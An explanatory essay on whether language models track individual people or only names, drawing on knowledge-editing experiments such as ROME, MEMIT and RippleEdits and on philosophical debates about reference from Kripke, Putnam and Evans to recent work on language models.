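C records which parts of the keys tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one when the prompt used the original wording, and it did so for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. They also tested prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer was true. The model gave the true answer the higher probability for 75.4 percent of these, down from 78.1 percent before editing.

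After the edit to Curie, the model also wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, although the edit mentioned neither. We would expect this if the state at the name is a bundle of loosely associated facts, because "medicine" would bring related material with it. But a model with an index for Curie would also have to write something about his work, and could invent a medical career to fit the new fact.

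The essence term makes it harder to use ROME to test for an index. If the model still continues "Pierre Curie is a" much as it did before the edit, that is partly because the search for v\* favored vectors that preserved this continuation. This similarity is therefore poor evidence that the model has an element for Curie that persists when his facts change. An experimenter would have to leave the term out or measure something it doesn't protect.

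### Which namesakes an edit reaches

The averaging in the first step removes much of what could distinguish two people with the same name. Suppose the key at a name is the sum of a fixed part and a part that depends on the preceding text. If the second part is an unrelated vector of length 1 in each of the 50 texts, its average has a length of 1/√50, or about 0.14. The fixed part remains, and it reflects the spelling and whatever the model associates with the name by default, which for "Michael Jordan" is probably the basketball player.

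For any other key k, the edit has a fraction of its full effect on the block's output:

effect at k = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Take keys with only two numbers, let C be the identity matrix, and let the edited key be (1, 0).

| Key | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), a namesake with the same key | 1.0 |
| (0.8, 0.6), a partly similar key | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), an unrelated key | 0.0 |
| (1, 0.75), the same key with something added | 1.0 |

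A more realistic C can reduce the edit's effect on similar keys. If the two numbers in a key tend to be large together, so that C has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the effect at (0.8, 0.6) falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But no choice of C can protect a namesake with the same key, because the formula always gives 1 when k = k\*.

On the person-index account, the first number in the last row could represent the name and the second an index for an obscure Michael Jordan. The index in his key would distinguish him from the basketball player, but the edit would still have its full effect on him. An edit that spreads to a namesake therefore shows that the edit followed the name, but the model may still have had something else to distinguish the two men.

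Word order matters too. In "Michael Jordan, the mycologist", the model reaches " Jordan" before it reads the profession, so the key there is the same as it would be for the basketball player after the same preceding text. The edit therefore has the same effect at that token for both men, whatever the model has learned about them, though later layers may still correct for it. In "the mycologist Michael Jordan", the profession comes first, so the key can differ. A fair test would put the distinguishing words first and compare the result with that for an unrelated person's name in the same position.

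CounterFact doesn't test whether an edit to one person also affects others with the same name. Its similar subjects have the same original answer as the edited subject (Marseille, for example, is in France, like Paris), but they don't necessarily have the same name. An edit could therefore score well on them and still affect everyone called Michael Jordan.

If an edit worked for its intended subject but did not affect a namesake in similar sentences, that would be evidence against the simplest name-string account. The fact-bundle account could still explain the result, because "mycologist" is a fact that could distinguish the two people.

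### A hundred facts about John Smith

Edits keyed to a person's name also have difficulty with several facts about the same person. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) examined this problem in MEMIT, which extends ROME to make many edits at once across several layers. They wrote 100 false facts about the same subject, "John Smith", for example that he plays basketball or comes from England. A second set used the same relations and answers but a different subject for each fact.

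MEMIT's success rate hardly changed as the number of edits grew, provided each edit was about a different subject. When all the edits were about John Smith, the rate fell sharply with only two edits and was below 50 percent with ten.

The cause is that every sentence begins with "John Smith", so the key at "Smith" is identical each time, but each fact needs a different value. A matrix can give only one output for one input. If k has length 1 and the m edits ask for changes d₁ to dₘ in the output, MEMIT's formula reduces, when C is c times the identity, to

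actual change = (d₁ + … + dₘ) / (m + c)

When c is small, this is the average of the changes. Suppose the basketball fact needs a change of (1, 0) and the England fact needs (0, 1). The edited matrix gives about (0.5, 0.5), so each fact gets half the change it needs. With 100 unrelated changes, each fact would get about a hundredth of the change it needs. Real changes overlap, so the loss should be less severe.

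Dong and colleagues' repair, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value that makes the model answer every question about John Smith correctly. In the small example, this value could be (1, 1), if later layers can use the rest of the question to select the relevant part.

| Model | 100 different subjects, MEMIT | John Smith, MEMIT | John Smith, MEMIT-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
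| GPT-J (6B) | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |

The repair recovers part of the loss. Dong and colleagues also report success rates above 90 percent where MEMIT's is around 50 percent, but the table does not support this for 100 edits.

A single merged vector can carry dozens of new facts about one subject, which fits the fact-bundle account fairly well. The vector also resembles the summed vectors in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers. But Dong and colleagues chose it because it produced the right answers, so their result shows that later layers can use such a vector, not that training normally produces one.

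The collision is weak evidence for or against any of the three accounts. When "John Smith" starts a sentence, no earlier text shows which John Smith is meant, so any model would have one key for all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer worked about as well with John Smith as with different subjects, although with different subjects it often worked less well than MEMIT. The conflict therefore comes from the editing method.

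The method hardly depends on whether a name belongs to one person. John Smith is among the most common names in English, and the 100 edits would be the same if half concerned one man and half concerned another. MEMIT-Merge is designed to combine them all into one value, so it would mix the two men's facts, as Llama-2 mistakenly mixed facts about different people in its biography of Dick Hanley.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found the same problem with a wider range of subjects, and also when they made edits one after another. CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject, so they built a data set of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They tested six editing methods on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. ROME, MEMIT and a related method all did markedly worse when the edits shared a subject. The other methods were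 less sensitive, but they were generally less effective to begin with.

They then compared sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences where the two subjects differed. The first edit was much less likely to survive when the last one had the same subject. The keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, as we would expect if keys depend almost entirely on the name. When ROME makes a second edit at the same key, it replaces the whole output for that key, so the first new fact survives only to the extent that the second value happens to preserve it.

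### Aliases, descriptions and other facts

RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), includes tests of whether edits carry over to aliases. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the test question is about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson.

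Cohen and colleagues edited models that are now old, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The edited models scored at least 86.8 percent on the alias questions in every setting, while methods that change the weights averaged between 38 and 66 percent over all kinds of question. The scores cover only edits that worked under the original name, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

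The alias scores are weaker evidence against the name-string account than they first seem, because an average over aliases that do and don't share words with the edited name can't show which kind the model handled. For example, "Prince Roger Nelson" begins with the edited name, "Prince", and the key at that word is the same whether or not "Roger Nelson" follows. ROME's edit therefore takes effect at the first word of the alias, and later layers can pick up the new sibling from there. The name-string account predicts that the edit will carry over to this alias, but that an edit to "Mark Twain" won't carry over to "Samuel Clemens", because those names share no words.

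RippleEdits also has a test closer to a definite description. It asks, for example, about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. On questions of this kind, GPT-2 XL scored much lower than on aliases:

| What the question tests | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| The edited subject, reached through another fact | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | 37.6% | 39.1% |
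| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 26.5% | 29.0% |

If the person-index account is right, a new sibling attached to Prince's index should be available whenever the model reaches that index, including through the description. The low scores in the first row seem to count against this, but the edit acts in only one or a few layers. If the model identifies Prince only after those layers, as Biran and colleagues found with other two-step questions, the edit could have no effect even if the model has a single index for him. The model could also have memorised some of the original answers without identifying the founder.

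Larger models did better when Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered between 66 and 91 percent of the questions that referred to the subject through another fact, and all the alias questions. They did not edit GPT-3's weights, but LLaMA with 7 billion parameters also scored 29 points higher on average with the prompt than with ROME. So at least some of the failures come from the editing method and don't show that the model can't connect the person with the description.

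The second row, perhaps the most surprising, covers questions that a new sibling should not affect, such as who Prince's mother is. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, but afterwards it got them right less than 40 percent of the time. The edit replaced one value at the name, and that value may well have carried several facts at once, as a bundle would. If more of the other facts had survived, the result would have fitted the fact-bundle, person-index and name-string accounts, because the edit would change only one entry in the bundle or one link in the index, and the name would stay the same.

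*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark and uses more recent models, but it has not made the results easier to interpret. It contains 311,000 edits drawn from Wikidata, covering 25 fields of knowledge. Two of its tests concern identity. "Subject Alias" measures whether an edit carries over to another name for the subject, and "Same Entity Recognition" measures whether the model can tell when two descriptions refer to the same thing.

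For all the tests of generalisation together, ROME made almost no difference in Llama-3.1 8B.

| Model | Unedited | After ROME | After the most successful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28.0% | 35.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-J | 33.0% | 45.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 51.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% |

The most successful method for the first two models sends questions related to an edit to a separate small model, and the most successful one for Llama puts examples in the prompt. Neither writes the new fact into the original model's weights. The scores also combine results for aliases, rephrasings, reversed questions and chains of several facts. Chen and colleagues report that most methods did worse when a question combined an alias with other difficulties, but the overall scores don't show how often an alias alone caused a failure.

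Alias tests also need care, because the edit itself can supply the alias. In one of their examples, the edit makes "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics)" a branch of construction engineering, and the test question is about geotechnics. The model could therefore answer correctly without having already learned that the two names are linked.

The test of whether two things are the same has different weaknesses. In one question, the model must say whether the editor of a book on German and Spanish legal theory also edited *Die Tätigkeit der Philosophen*. The right answer is yes, because Frieder Otto Wolf edited both, but a model could reach it by retrieving his name twice and comparing the spelling. A model that tends to say yes would also do well, because Chen and colleagues define the test so that the two descriptions always refer to the same thing. Two different editors with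 the same name would make a better test, because a model that compared only the names would answer incorrectly.

An edit's failure under an alias doesn't by itself show that the model tracks names, because the edit may be too shallow to work even under the original name. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure in models edited with a whole passage instead of a single statement. These models can often reproduce the passage but can't reliably answer questions about the individual facts in it.

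They trace this partly to the way editing methods use the passage. Earlier sentences help the model predict later ones, so the later ones seem easier to learn than they are. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction error fell towards the end of new passages before any editing, even when the researchers shuffled the sentences. Their remedy randomly shifts the position information for the preceding text during editing, so that the model can rely less on that text. It improved results with five editing methods on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

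Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed in much the same way when trained on only one biography per person. An experimenter should therefore first check that an edited model can answer a direct question about the new fact, worded several ways, under the original name. A failure under "Samuel Clemens" suggests that the fact is tied to "Mark Twain" only if the model passes this check.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

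All these experiments face the objection that an edit shows where a researcher can change a model's answers, not where the model stored the old ones. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made this objection precise. If the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, an edit should work best in the layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact.

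"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compares the results of causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, with the success of edits to 652 facts in GPT-J. In layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

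ROME's effectiveness may partly explain this result. Its average score was above 96 percent in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never improved the prediction by more than 3.2 percentage points.

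They suggest this happens because each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of those layers does not confirm that the fact was stored there before.

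Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to reveal the role of the last subject token, and they accept that ROME works better at that token than at others. They also note that they used two models of at most 6 billion parameters and short English prompts about simple facts. In their view, tracing shows where a model's states carry information about a fact, which is a separate question from where a researcher can best intervene to edit it.

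Given this objection, if changing a matrix at "Pierre Curie" changes the profession the model gives for him, that does not show that the matrix stored his profession, let alone an index for him.

An edit can succeed even if the edited layer never stored the original fact, but this objection has less force against tests of how far an edit spreads. Suppose an experimenter edits a model so that Mark Twain has a twin brother, and the model then gives Samuel Clemens one as well, although the edit never mentioned that name. This would tell us about the model and not only about the edit, because something in the model must connect the two names, whether or not the edited layer had ever stored a fact about either. It would not establish that the model has an index for the person, separate from the facts about him, because the connection could still be a shared set of facts or a step that turns one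 name into the other.

### A Gödel and Schmidt edit

A stronger test would change many facts at once, along the lines of Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt. The experimenter would edit a model to attribute the proof of the incompleteness theorem and the rest of Gödel's career to Schmidt, and Schmidt's obscure career to Gödel. RippleEdits and UniEdit don't cover such an exchange, because each entry in these benchmarks tests the effects of a single changed fact.

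Asking the edited model who each man is only checks whether the edits worked. If they did, the model will identify Schmidt as the famous logician on any of the three accounts, because the edits made that the right answer. Asking where Gödel was born would not do much to distinguish the accounts either. If the experimenter left his birthplace unedited and the model still answered "Brünn", the name, the bundle or the index could have preserved it.

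It would be more informative to teach the model a new fact before the exchange, for example that Gödel has a twin brother. On the fact-bundle account, the model attaches the twin to the state it has for Gödel at the time, and this state consists of his other facts. Suppose that each man has ten equally important facts, none of them shared, and that the experimenter exchanges k of them. The similarity to Gödel's original state is then

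Gödel's new state: (10 − k)/10

Schmidt's new state: k/10

From the sixth exchange on, Schmidt's state is closer than Gödel's to the original state, so the twin should move to Schmidt on this account and stay with Gödel on the other two.

An alias can separate those two. Suppose the model has also learned a second name for Gödel that shares no words with the original, and the experimenter uses only the original name for the twin and for the exchange. The three accounts predict different sets of answers after most of the facts have changed places.

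| Who has a twin brother? | Name-string | Fact-bundle | Person-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | no | yes |
| Schmidt | no | yes | no |
| Gödel, under his second name | no | yes | yes |

The fact-bundle account predicts a yes in the last row because the second name still retrieves Gödel's original facts. The person-index account predicts a yes only if the model has learned to connect both names to one index.

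This experiment would work better with two invented people than with Gödel and Schmidt, whose story a model may have learned. The training data would need enough varied biographies of the invented people for the model to recall facts about them by name. ROME would be awkward for the exchange because its essence term would help to keep Gödel a logician and several edits to his name would interfere with one another. Its edits also work in only one direction, so changing what Gödel did would not change whom the model names as the author of the theorem. Further training on new documents would avoid some of these problems but might also overwrite the twin. The experimenter would need to teach the model a similar fact about a third person and check that it survived.

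The exchange would also have to change Gödel's state before the layers that look up the twin. Otherwise, the model could still use his original bundle of facts to find the twin, and the result would look like evidence for an index.

A mixed state would delay the point at which the twin moves. In the three-part sum, where N, F and P are the squared lengths of the name, the facts and the index, Schmidt becomes the better match when

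k > 5 × (1 + (N + P)/F)

If the name and the index together count for half as much as the facts, the twin moves away from Gödel at the eighth exchange instead of the sixth. If they count for at least as much as the facts, it stays with Gödel through all ten exchanges. That result would be evidence against a pure bundle, but facts could still make up nearly half of the state.

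## Whether a model's internals can settle whom a name refers to

Suppose the exchange between Gödel and Schmidt gave exactly the result that the person-index account predicts, and researchers found the component responsible. They would have shown that the model has something that stands for one individual, but not that this individual is Kurt Gödel, the man born in Brünn. Externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker, would say that nothing inside the model can settle whether it is.

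### One set of weights, two histories

An externalist could argue for this in three steps:

1. Two training histories could produce identical weights.
2. The texts in the two histories could descend from different people with the same name.
3. The name would then refer to one person in the first model's output and to the other person in the second model's output.

So the weights alone don't fix whom the name refers to.

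The argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" is made of XYZ, not H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had all the same beliefs about "water". Putnam held that they still referred to different substances.

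The first premise is hard to deny. Training computes weights from files and settings:

weights = Train(texts, starting values, order of the texts)

The people whom the texts are about don't appear in this formula. If someone runs the same calculation twice on the same files, the weights will be the same. (Real hardware can introduce small rounding differences, but these have nothing to do with the people either.)

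The second premise looks more demanding, because the files have to match character for character. For Gödel, they would match only in a world where another baby received his name and had the same recorded life. But one case is enough for the argument, and it can involve an obscure person. Suppose a clerk in 1802 wrote "Maria Huber sold the mill" in a town where two cousins had that name, and no other text mentions either of them. The sentence could have come about in several ways.

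| History | Who sold the mill | Whom the clerk meant | Referent by description | Referent by causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | elder cousin | elder cousin | elder | elder |
| B | younger cousin | younger cousin | younger | younger |
| C | elder cousin | younger cousin, by mistake | elder | younger |

A model trained on this sentence would have the same weights in all three histories. If the name refers to whoever fits the description, its referent differs between A and B. If the name refers to the person at the start of the causal chain, its referent also differs between A and C. The weights alone therefore can't settle whom the name refers to, even if Kripke is wrong about the cluster theory, because who fits a description also depends on the world.

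The third premise assumes that the model's words refer to someone. If they don't, the weights still can't settle whom a name refers to, simply because it refers to no one.

### What Luke said about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen defend the assumption with the example of Luke, a student whose only information about Giuseppe Peano comes from one sentence, which states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano, which means his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone.

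On this view, Luke differs from the ants in that he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. A model could learn from the same sentence and repeat the mistake. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings it learns from have a history that connects them to Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that history. This is their reply to a possible objection that the model has only ever received strings of symbols, and that strings don't determine what they refer to.

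If they are right, a researcher using a probe could be misled about whom a name refers to. For example, a model's state at "Peano" might contain only "incompleteness" and "1931", which fit Gödel, even though the name refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, and they don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. The most serious doubt they discuss is that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a name as others do. A child can have such an intention without being able to explain it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this doubt, pointing out that Kripke required such an intention.

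Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If he writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would presumably accept that he is referring to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human with intentions, so his case doesn't resolve the harder doubt.

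Even if the doubt is justified, the weights alone don't settle whom a name refers to. The required intention is to refer to whomever one's sources referred to, and two models with identical weights presumably either both have it or both lack it. If both have it, "Maria Huber" can still refer to the elder Maria Huber when one model uses it and to the younger when the other does, because their sources referred to different people.

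Baggio and Murphy's reply, *On the referential capacity of language models*, published on the online linguistics archive LingBuzz, accepts the argument for a narrow class of expressions that includes names. They also give a reason for wanting it to be right. If "Peano" in a model's biography of him referred to nobody, the claim that Peano taught in Bologna would be false only under a reader's interpretation. But they object that the argument doesn't extend to most other words. The history of the word "democracy" doesn't start from an object, and it is unclear what "here" would refer to when a model produces it.

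This limits the scope of the argument without affecting people's names. Another of their objections, which does affect names, is that models process tokens, and a token is often a fragment with no history of naming anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, plausibly answer this kind of worry by arguing that a program trained on single letters could still produce words that refer, if it were sensitive to how the letters in its training text formed words.

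Baggio and Murphy's deepest objection is that people, rather than words, refer, and that they do so using mental systems that models lack. By the end of the commentary they deny that a model's words can refer at all, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier concession about names. They suggest that a model's text can still be about Peano, in the sense that it has the same subject as it would if a person had written it.

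They also imagine a model trained on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and suppose that it writes as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think this would obviously have no philosophical importance. If the trails happened to match Wikipedia exactly, the two models could have identical weights, even though the names in the first model's training text referred to no one. An externalist would say that "Peano" refers to Peano only in the second model's output.

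### Copies and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models, like libraries or printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. On this view, a model's words can refer only derivatively, as a photocopy's do. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the author's original did, even if a faulty machine copied it by accident.

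A photocopier example makes the third premise of the identical-weights argument very plausible. If someone uses the same machine to copy two letters with the same wording, one about each Maria Huber, the copies look alike but are about different women.

Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, which seems to be a problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name from its texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its name comes from one source and its structure from another. They think that models do something similar on a larger scale, arranging words in ways that depend on whether their training text makes sense. The same sentence wouldn't be meaningful if a program produced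 it by choosing words at random.

They find it harder to explain names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, give that figure an unrelated new name, and state true facts about the person without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text used it for him, so the model could not have inherited the reference.

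A defender of bibliotechnism could look for a human source elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

| Possible source of the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| The model's makers | The "same" model could come from a team that wanted only to measure sentence probabilities |
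| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could generate the same prompt |
| The reader | A reader can equally well understand words that the wind wrote in sand, which seem to mean nothing |

The fourth alternative, which they call the most promising, is that the model itself has something like an intention to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a philosophical theory, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this theory, the example would be evidence that models have them. They present this as conditional because they did not systematically test how reliably models can do such tasks.

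The second objection is relevant to the identical-weights argument because both compare two copies of one model with different histories. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that the makers' purposes should determine whether the model's words mean anything. An externalist can agree and still hold that the people who wrote the training texts determine whom a name refers to.

Internal evidence could also bear on whom a coined name refers to. The description of Marion Starlight doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly, since the best-known pamphlet about the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. If the model's state at "Marion Starlight" led to other facts about Robespierre from the first sentence on, that would support the view that the model had chosen him and made a mistake in describing him. If the state favoured Robespierre only after several sentences, the model may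 have written the description first and then found a person to fit it. But this evidence would link the new name only to the model's state for "Robespierre", and a history would still have to link that state to the man.

### Lucie's credit score

In an older example, from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a woman called Lucie applies for a mortgage. SmartCredit, a neural network that is not a language model, gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. The network learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Its input for Lucie is a list of about 100,000 numbers, which cover such things as her finances and whom she follows on social media. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the score a judgement about Lucie.

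Her name plays little part in the calculation. The output might therefore mean only that someone with all the properties on the list is high risk, and the bank adds the assumption that Lucie is that person. But a list this long is likely to contain errors. Even if each entry independently had a 99.99 percent chance of being right, only about one list in 22,000 would be entirely right. In all other cases, the output would be about someone who fits the list exactly, which Lucie would not, and probably no one else would either. A cluster theory would work better here because it allows for some errors.

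Cappelen and Dever prefer to treat the list as a mental file. They follow the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a body of information is about its dominant source. Suppose Lucie's list includes another customer's missed payment. The file is still about Lucie, because its most important entries came from her, and the missed payment is an error in it.

The dominant source can change. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later a stranger settles there. The older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the man who left. As they learn more about the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source of what they associate with the name, and eventually "Turnip" refers to him.

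Cappelen and Dever go further than the identical-weights argument. They think that what users want to know partly determines which information counts as dominant, so a file could come to be about something else even if its contents stayed the same. They conclude that inspecting a system can't reveal everything about the content of its classifications. Someone who finds it implausible that users' interests could change whom a file is about can reject this part of the theory and keep the rest.

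Their principle doesn't quite fit their own example, because it concerns information that a system receives in training. SmartCredit was trained on other people's cases and received Lucie's data only when she applied. She resembles a person introduced in a prompt rather than Barack Obama, whom a language model learned about in training. The idea of a dominant source can cover both cases, but SmartCredit's weights would contain no trace of Lucie. Lockdown, another of their invented systems, is a simpler example of the same point. It tells people whether it is safe to go outdoors, and the same program gives a verdict about Oslo when Albert runs it in Oslo and about Stockholm when Beth runs it in Stockholm.

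### Producers and consumers of names

Much of this debate asks whether a model meets the conditions for having thoughts about things. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that this is the wrong test of whether its words have meaning. Speakers join a language that already exists, so using a word meaningfully may require less than having a thought with the same content.

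Grindrod applies Evans's later account, on which each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add new information from meeting them. Consumers use the name with the information already available, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". In his view, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, and its words refer but depend on people who dealt with the bearers directly.

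Shared names are a problem for this account. Kripke relies on the speaker's intentions to separate the bearers of a name, and Evans also relies on an intention to take part in one naming practice rather than another. Grindrod tries to do without intentions. He mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. On this proposal, a model's state at " Jordan" could leave open whether the text is about the basketball player or the mycologist, and the next paragraph could settle it.

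A person index might help to settle which Michael Jordan a model is referring to. If the model had separate elements for the two men, and only one was active when it wrote "Michael Jordan", that would be a reason to connect the name with the documents about that man. The model's internal state would then help to choose between the candidates supplied by its training history. The photocopier comparison doesn't help with this choice, because a model that has learned from documents about both men isn't copying any single document.

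### Use, function and internal organisation

Other philosophers give more weight to what happens inside a system. Lederman and Mahowald describe a proposal by Piantadosi and Hill that meaning consists in the relations among concepts, which a model can represent without encountering the things themselves. Schüle similarly compares a model's vectors to Frege's senses. Like a sense, a vector depends on the rest of the language, and a word can have one even if it has no referent.

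This kind of content could be entirely internal. But two models with identical weights have identical relations among their vectors, so "Maria Huber" would have the same sense in both even when it referred to different women. Frege held that sense determines reference, but a sense of this kind couldn't determine it. Internal relations could perhaps explain how a model represents someone as a logician or as Viennese. They seem least able to explain how it represents one particular person, because a second person could fit the same pattern exactly.

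Theories based on function usually depend on a model's history as well as its internals. Grindrod discusses Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. They suggest that a model can acquire such functions when people reward it for true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning. Either way, inspecting the weights wouldn't show which functions the model had acquired.

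Cappelen and Dever describe a well-known problem for such theories. Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, created by accident. He has no evolutionary history, so his states have no functions, and on these theories he has no thoughts. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to give internal organisation more weight. But it is less clear that Swampman's apparent memory of a primary school classmate would be about a boy he had never met.

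A model's internal organisation could still determine whether its words mean anything. Grindrod also considers Ruth Millikan's theory that words have meaning because they serve purposes that lead people to keep using them. A program that chooses each word based only on the previous one doesn't pick up those purposes. A large model might, because it has learned much more about when and why people use a word.

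*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that reference can look too thin if it is only a historical chain from a model's output back through its training data to an object. The concern is fair, because a chain from "Gödel" to Gödel doesn't explain how a model keeps facts about him together, or why a fact it learns under one of his names does or doesn't appear when another is used.

### Having an index and referring to a person

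The experiments address this narrower question, which externalism does not settle. A model could have a person index for someone who doesn't exist, and indexes and referents can fail to match in other ways too.

| Possible case | Indexes in the model | Whom the names refer to |
|---|---|---|
| It learns about Daphne Barrington, an invented film director | one | nobody |
| It merges the swimmer and the football man called Dick Hanley | one | either man, depending on the use |
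| It never connects "Mark Twain" with "Samuel Clemens" | two | one man |
| It tracks only the spelling "Peano" | none | Peano, if Mandelkern and Linzen are right |

Finding an index therefore doesn't establish reference, and failing to find one doesn't rule it out. Experimenters need to know whom names refer to before they start. Sakata and colleagues took their labels for which Georgia each sentence concerned from a data set, not from the model. If someone wrongly labelled half the sentences about one Dick Hanley as being about a different man, they would conclude that the model had failed to separate two men.

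In the theory of mental files, a file contains a bundle of facts but is still about an individual. So when researchers find "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" in the model's state at the end of Joe Montana's name, they haven't shown that the model fails to track the man, because those could be the entries in his file. Unlike a mere bundle, a file would outlast changes to its entries, and the tests with changed facts are designed to detect this.

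Lucie's list may not even meet that standard, since SmartCredit could assemble it for one decision and then discard it. If Cappelen and Dever are right that the list is about her anyway, a model could refer to people with very little internal structure. In that case, even if the fact-bundle account were entirely correct about a model's internals, the bundle could still be about Gödel.

Each kind of evidence therefore answers a different question.

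| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Probes | What information does the state at a name contain? |
| Patching, ablation and steering | Which parts of the state affect the model's answers? |
| Tests with namesakes, aliases and changed facts | Does the model have an element that works as one individual's would? |
| Internal states while the model writes an ambiguous or newly coined name | Which of its stored people, if any, is the model drawing on? |
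| Records of who wrote the training texts, and about whom | Which people could the name refer to? |
| Philosophical cases such as Luke, Lucie and Marion Starlight | What connects a name to one of those people? |
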